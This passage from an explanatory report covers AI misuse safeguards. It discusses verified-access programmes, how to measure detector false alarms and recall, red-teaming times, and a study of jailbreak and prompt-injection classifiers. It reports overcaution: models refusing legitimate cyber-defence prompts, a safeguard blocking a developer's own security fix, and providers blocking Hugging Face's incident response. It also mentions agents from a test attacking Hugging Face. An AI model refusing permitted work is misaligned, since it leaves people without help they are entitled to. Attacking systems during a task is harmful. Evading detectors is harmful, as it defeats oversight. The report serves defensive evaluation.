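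| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for Red Team Access have to show that they do red-team work, for example with an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or, in some cases, a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government. At every level, it prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and physical damage. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester is still subject to the usual biology safeguards.

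Anthropic also has a way to help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. A user who can't give the model instructions can't easily ask it for an attack. Restricting access this way lowers $L$ instead of $p$, so the tools could help people the company knows little about. They are much less useful to a tester who needs to prove that an attack works.

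### Objections to verification

Many security professionals resent having to ask permission. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry post by a developer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it before it could make the change. He objects to waiting days for approval, giving up exemptions from data retention and handing over an identity document.

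A two-day target does little harm to someone who applies before a project starts, and Anthropic gives applicants for the higher levels a lower level while they wait, if they qualify for it. But two days is a long time during an attack, and two weeks is worse, so a company that may need these capabilities in an emergency has to apply in advance.

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported users' fears that their identity data would be stored and reused, which Anthropic denied. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies under Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic can view the records, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. Persona may use the data only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and must delete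 it within set limits. These rules restrict deliberate reuse, but the documents could still be stolen.

techtipsy is only partly right about data retention. Anthropic requires it by default, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats retention as a separate question, so Daybreak approval neither removes an existing exemption nor grants one.

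A service that keeps no history can't look for patterns across requests, so it has to rely more on judging each one. That is probably why OpenAI adds request-level blocks for API customers with zero data retention. Some customers will reasonably accept more false alarms in return for privacy.

The most serious of techtipsy's objections is that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open models without safeguards. He eventually used an open model to fix his own problem. $L$ is the difference between the harm with the service's help and the harm without it, so if an open model can do the same job, refusing prevents very little. The objection is strong for finding ordinary flaws in one's own code, but much weaker for abilities that no open model has, which are the best reason to run a verification programme.

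Some honest users can't get verified access. One biology researcher complains in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that individuals can't apply for OpenAI's biology programme, although many people in the researcher's laboratory use individual subscriptions. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overrule a failed verification. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected users and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. A company that makes verification the main remedy for false alarms should also let people challenge verification mistakes.

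Verified accounts are also worth stealing. In the invented service, one account in 5,000 is misused. If thieves controlled one in 5,000 verified accounts, the programme would have the same base rate of misuse as the public service, but with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI therefore requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key, and a user who recovers an account with a recovery key must wait 48 hours. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and currently makes organisations in Defense Access replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys there. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices and background checks.

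These measures don't stop a verified employee from misusing the access, so both companies still monitor approved users and can withdraw approval. If an account's behaviour changes suddenly, such as when it sends requests unlike any before and from a new location, the service should also rely less on the account's verified status until the user confirms their identity again.

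## Measuring false alarms and misses, and correcting the system

The thresholds, cascades and account rules described so far depend on the detector's false-alarm rate and recall. A service can measure the false-alarm rate fairly well because harmless traffic is plentiful. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody sees the harmful requests that the detector misses.

### From the first threshold to launch

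A service can work in this order:

1. Set the threshold on harmless requests that played no part in training the detector.
2. Run the detector in shadow mode, where it scores live requests but doesn't act on them.
3. Have people label a random sample of the flags as right or wrong.
4. Launch, starting with a small share of traffic.
5. Track appeals and keep labelling new samples.

The first threshold is a guess, because live traffic differs from any test set. Cunningham and colleagues set their two earliest systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Claude's users probably ask about different things from the people in WildChat, and the mix of topics changes from month to month and from model to model. A service with many biologists among its customers could just as easily have a higher refusal rate on live traffic than on WildChat.

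Shadow mode measures the live rate before the new system affects anyone. It also shows how many checks the verifier will have to handle and which topics attract flags. Anthropic's shadow run lasted from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The old safeguards should stay on during a shadow run, since a month without any would let about 3,000 harmful requests through in the invented service. Shadow mode can't show how people will react, because the new system isn't yet refusing requests that users could reword or appeal, and attackers can't probe it.

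The flag rate from a shadow run is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct flags. In the invented service the two are almost the same (0.1009% and 0.1%) because misuse is so rare. But if attackers sent an extra 100,000 harmful requests one day, the flag rate would rise to about 1% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1%. Labels separate the two:

$$f = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times (1 - \text{precision})}{1-\pi}$$

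Here $f$ is the detector's false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate, as in the first section.

When precision is low, a sample of flags contains few correct ones. If reviewers read 1,000 flags and find nine correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%. Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate even more. If they wrongly called 2% of the false alarms harmful, they would count about 290 correct flags in a day's 10,090 instead of 90, making the detector look about three times as precise as it is. A second person should therefore re-read every flag that the first reviewer calls harmful, which is little extra work. Neither reviewer should see the detector's score, because it could influence their judgment.

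After launch, appeals help reveal mistakes but are a poor measure of how common those mistakes are. If the invented service refused every flagged request and all users were equally likely to appeal, about 99% of appeals would come from harmless users. If a verifier checked flagged requests before the service refused them, about 70% would. A service that upholds most of its appeals may therefore be working as designed, unless it upholds more than its measured precision predicts.

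Appeals are a biased sample of refusals, because many honest users give up and some attackers appeal to learn where the boundary is. The service should therefore keep labelling a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. It should also re-label old samples whenever its rules change, because a request that was rightly refused under the old rules may be acceptable under the new ones.

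### How many harmless requests are enough

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on $N$ harmless requests. The calculation used earlier for a false-alarm budget gives the 95% upper bound, $a$, on its true false-alarm rate:

$$(1-a)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad a \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

To confirm a rate below 0.01%, a service therefore needs about 30,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. If there are some false alarms, it needs more:

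| False alarms seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Requests needed to confirm 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 105,000 |
| 12 | 19.4/N | 194,000 |

Good detectors often fail the smallest test. A detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.005%, half the limit, would raise at least one false alarm in 30,000 requests, and so fail, 78% of the time. With 200,000 requests, it would be allowed up to 12 false alarms and would pass about 79% of the time.

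The formula assumes that requests are independent, but false alarms cluster by user, so 30,000 requests from 50 accounts contain much less information than 30,000 requests from 30,000 accounts. A random sample from all live traffic mostly avoids this problem. It also needs little labelling, because reviewers only have to read the flagged requests.

A service with 10 million requests a day will soon have a very precise estimate of its overall false-alarm rate, but its estimates for small groups of users will be less precise. If toxicologists send 3,000 requests in a month and the detector flags none of them, this shows only that their false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%.

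### Estimating recall

Reading a random sample of unflagged requests is a slow way to find misses when they are rare. In the invented service, only about one unflagged request in a million is harmful, so reviewers would have to read three million requests for a 95% chance of finding even one. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours. A smaller audit can't rule out a much higher rate of misses. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged requests and found nothing, up to 0.01% of unflagged requests could still be harmful. At that rate, the system would miss about 1,000 harmful requests a day, and its recall would be 8% instead of 90%.

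Random audits are more useful for detecting a major failure, such as a whole category of misuse that the detector misses. They also intrude on the privacy of people whose requests never looked suspicious.

Auditing requests that score just below the threshold is much more efficient. In the earlier table of detector settings, loosening the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% raised recall from 90% to 95%. About 90,000 requests a day fall between those two settings, and five of them are harmful. If the verifier reads all 90,000 and its errors are independent of the detector's, it will send about 1,800 harmless requests and nearly all of the harmful ones to human reviewers, who will need about 90 hours to read them at three minutes each. This audit shows how many misses lie just below the threshold, but it doesn't cover harmful requests with very low scores, which are the ones a skilled attacker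 tries to produce.

Planted test cases are harmful requests that the company sends through its own system to see whether the safeguards stop them. They test everything between the request and the response, so they can reveal that a verifier is timing out or that an update has disconnected the detector. If the safeguards stop 90 of 100 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for recall on that kind of request is about 82% to 95%. The company should keep these cases out of the training data and change them often, or the detector may learn to recognize these particular cases. It also has to exclude them from its traffic statistics, because even 100 planted requests a day would double the invented service's apparent base rate.

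The company can also check the detector against real misuse that it learns about from other sources. Suppose outside reports and police inquiries lead it to 40 harmful requests, and its logs show that the detector flagged 30 of them. The estimated recall is then 75%, with a confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. This estimate is too high if the people who reported the cases tend to notice the same obvious misuse as the detector.

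Red-teaming looks for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Red-teamers often report a discovery rate, such as the 0.005 to 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the four rounds that Cunningham and colleagues report. Subtracting this rate from one doesn't give recall, because an attacker may send thousands of queries to perfect a single technique that may then work on many harmful questions.

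The time it takes to find an attack is another measure of how much effort is needed to get past the safeguards. Against the oldest of Anthropic's four systems, red-teamers found four attacks that worked on all eight test questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the next system took 100 hours. But the one serious vulnerability in the newest system, which didn't work on every question, took 30 hours to find, so times don't rank the systems clearly either. They also depend on the attackers' skill, tools and pay. Discovery rates and times are most useful for comparing two versions of a system when the same people attack both with the same questions.

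### Testing on sources left out of training

A detector can also do well on a test simply because the test resembles its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect in classifiers that detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model will read). He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple probes on the activations of four open models.

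The usual test trains on some prompts from every dataset and tests on others. Fomin compared this with a stricter test that trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out. He merged two datasets that were nearly alike, then left out each dataset in turn.

He compared the tests by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For the probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the area fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. The probe therefore ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly on familiar sources and about one in 11 on unfamiliar ones. Across the four models, the area fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six with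 official test sets.

The results for harmless prompts matter most for setting a threshold. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the same method wrongly flagged these shares of each left-out source:

| Left-out harmless source | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| softAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 17.4% |

The average is 6.8%, but a company that summarises office email might see closer to 17%. Recall varied just as much. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, while the probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

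One likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with up to 96.6% accuracy, and 11 of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the source often reveals whether a prompt is malicious. This can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both kinds. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop, since removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result. He tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

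The study used fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the probes would work against an attacker who adapts. But its results are a strong reason to use shadow mode, because a company's own traffic is another source that the detector wasn't trained on. Recall can't be measured in an equivalent way, and the best available substitute is to test on attacks by people whose work wasn't used in training, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they compared their probes with other classifiers.

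Fomin also tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge, using four differently worded prompts. Depending on the wording, it caught between 11% and 93% of planted instructions, with false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A company that uses a language model to label flags should compare its labels with human labels before relying on it, and again if the company changes the prompt's wording.

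### Who the false alarms stop

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable on average can still leave one group of people hardly able to use the service. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two text classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Someone who compared them only on WildChat would have missed this difference.

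To find such a group, a service needs requests it knows are legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI used 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The researchers studied refusals by the models themselves, not by separate detectors, but the same kind of test works for both.

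The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused none about reading logs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%.

"Refused" here includes answers that suggested asking a professional and answers too general to act on. The team found them by searching for typical phrases. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale's website, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% outright refusals, which doesn't match the paper's broader definition.

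Prompts with attack-like words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but it sorted existing prompts by keyword, so the groups probably also differ in what the students wanted. The rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words, and that these prompts account for roughly 40 of the 291 refusals. Ignoring a list of suspicious words would therefore not solve the problem. The paper's analysis supports this, since a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than keywords did.

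Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. The model refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some caution about such claims is reasonable, because attackers make them too. Verified access avoids this problem by attaching the authorisation to the account, where it is harder to fake. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack-like words and a claim of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because it appears to rest on only about ten prompts.

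All three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful. A service could collect a few thousand legitimate prompts from each profession it worries about and run them through every new version of its safeguards.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, Bianco (2026) argues that a refusal harms a defender more during an attack, when time is short. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents from an OpenAI test. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and that the safeguards couldn't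 tell a responder from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Bianco says this delayed the response but also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that a company in the middle of an incident can't risk having its account flagged. A rule that counts flags per account would treat a burst of malware analysis as highly suspicious.

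Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Cisco makes one for security teams. Cisco also sells a product called AI Defense and plans to add Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to it (Chang and Varakantam, 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*). Bianco wants organisations to control their own safeguards, or at least to have a second model ready for when the first refuses. One well-documented incident shows that the problem is real, but he gives no figures on how often it happens.

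His advice to monitor refusal rates is sound whatever one thinks of his wider argument. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* (2026), a newsletter published two days later, recommends testing models several times on an organisation's own cases and recording how often each model returns a usable answer. Talos had tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. A security team could replay the records of a past incident through its chosen model to find refusals before the next attack.

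### Moving the threshold or retraining

A service that finds too many errors can move the threshold or improve the detector. Moving the threshold takes minutes but trades one kind of error for the other. Retraining on better examples can move the whole ROC curve and reduce both. Here is what each repair might do in the invented service if it refuses every flagged request, with a miss still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm:

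| Repair | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Raise the threshold | 80% | 0.03% | 20 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| Lower the threshold | 95% | 1% | 5 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| Retrain | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The original threshold was already about right for these costs, so moving it either way makes the total worse. Only a better detector helps.

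Retraining works best when the company first defines more precisely what it wants to block, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 biology update. If its rules forbid "dangerous biology" without defining it, the people or models that label the training data will disagree about which requests count, and the detector will learn an imprecise boundary. The most useful new examples are pairs of requests just on either side of the boundary, such as a question about how a toxin harms nerves and one about how to produce it in quantity.

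Retraining can also have the same effect as changing the threshold. If a company adds only harmless examples, taken from successful appeals, the detector may give lower scores to everything on those topics, including harmful requests. To rule this out, the company should check whether the new detector raises fewer false alarms than the old one at the same recall. It also has to set the threshold again, because a score of 0.9 may not mean what it did before, and then give the new version its own shadow run.

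The scores of false alarms often show which repair is needed. If most of them score just above the threshold and hardly any correct flags do, raising the threshold will remove them with few extra misses. If their scores are as high as those of real attacks, no threshold can separate the two.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| The service upholds more appeals than its measured precision predicts | The threshold is too low, or the detector applies the rules more broadly than the reviewers do | Label a random sample of refusals, then raise the threshold or rewrite the rules and retrain |
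| The verifier has a growing backlog | The first threshold is too low for the verifier's capacity, or a model update or news event has raised scores | Compare scores from before and after the rise, then adjust the threshold or add capacity |
| Flags are concentrated in one profession | The detector reacts to a topic or vocabulary instead of harmful intent, or a new rule covers ordinary work | Test known legitimate requests from that profession, then retrain or change the rule |
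| Flags fall suddenly | Part of the system has failed, or an update to the guarded model has changed the probe's scores | Send planted test cases at once |
| Confirmed flags fall but total flags don't | Attackers have found a way past the detector, or the verifier has started to miss them | Test the two stages separately and start new red-teaming |

The total number of flags is a poor guide to whether attackers are evading the detector. If attackers learned to evade the invented service's detector completely, the daily total would fall from 10,090 to about 10,000, a change of less than 1% that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. The number of flags confirmed by the verifier would fall from about 285 to 200, which is easy to notice, so a service should track confirmed flags separately. If the total falls by several thousand, a fault in the system is much more likely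 than thousands of users changing their behaviour overnight.

A cluster of refusals can also have several causes at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* describes a wave of complaints in late October 2026 from game developers and people who do reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Users believed Anthropic had told Claude not to recreate specific existing games, though the company hadn't confirmed this. If such a rule exists, refusing to clone a game is intended, and retraining a detector wouldn't change that. But developers also said Claude's safeguards had blocked work on their own games' anti-cheat protection, which looks more like a false alarm.

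OpenAI faced similar complaints, including one from a user who said it had banned him for examining Samsung televisions with its coding tool. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. To find the cause of blocks like these, the company has to record which rule, detector or model refusal stopped each request. Without that record, it could spend weeks retraining a detector when the cause was a sentence in the model's instructions.
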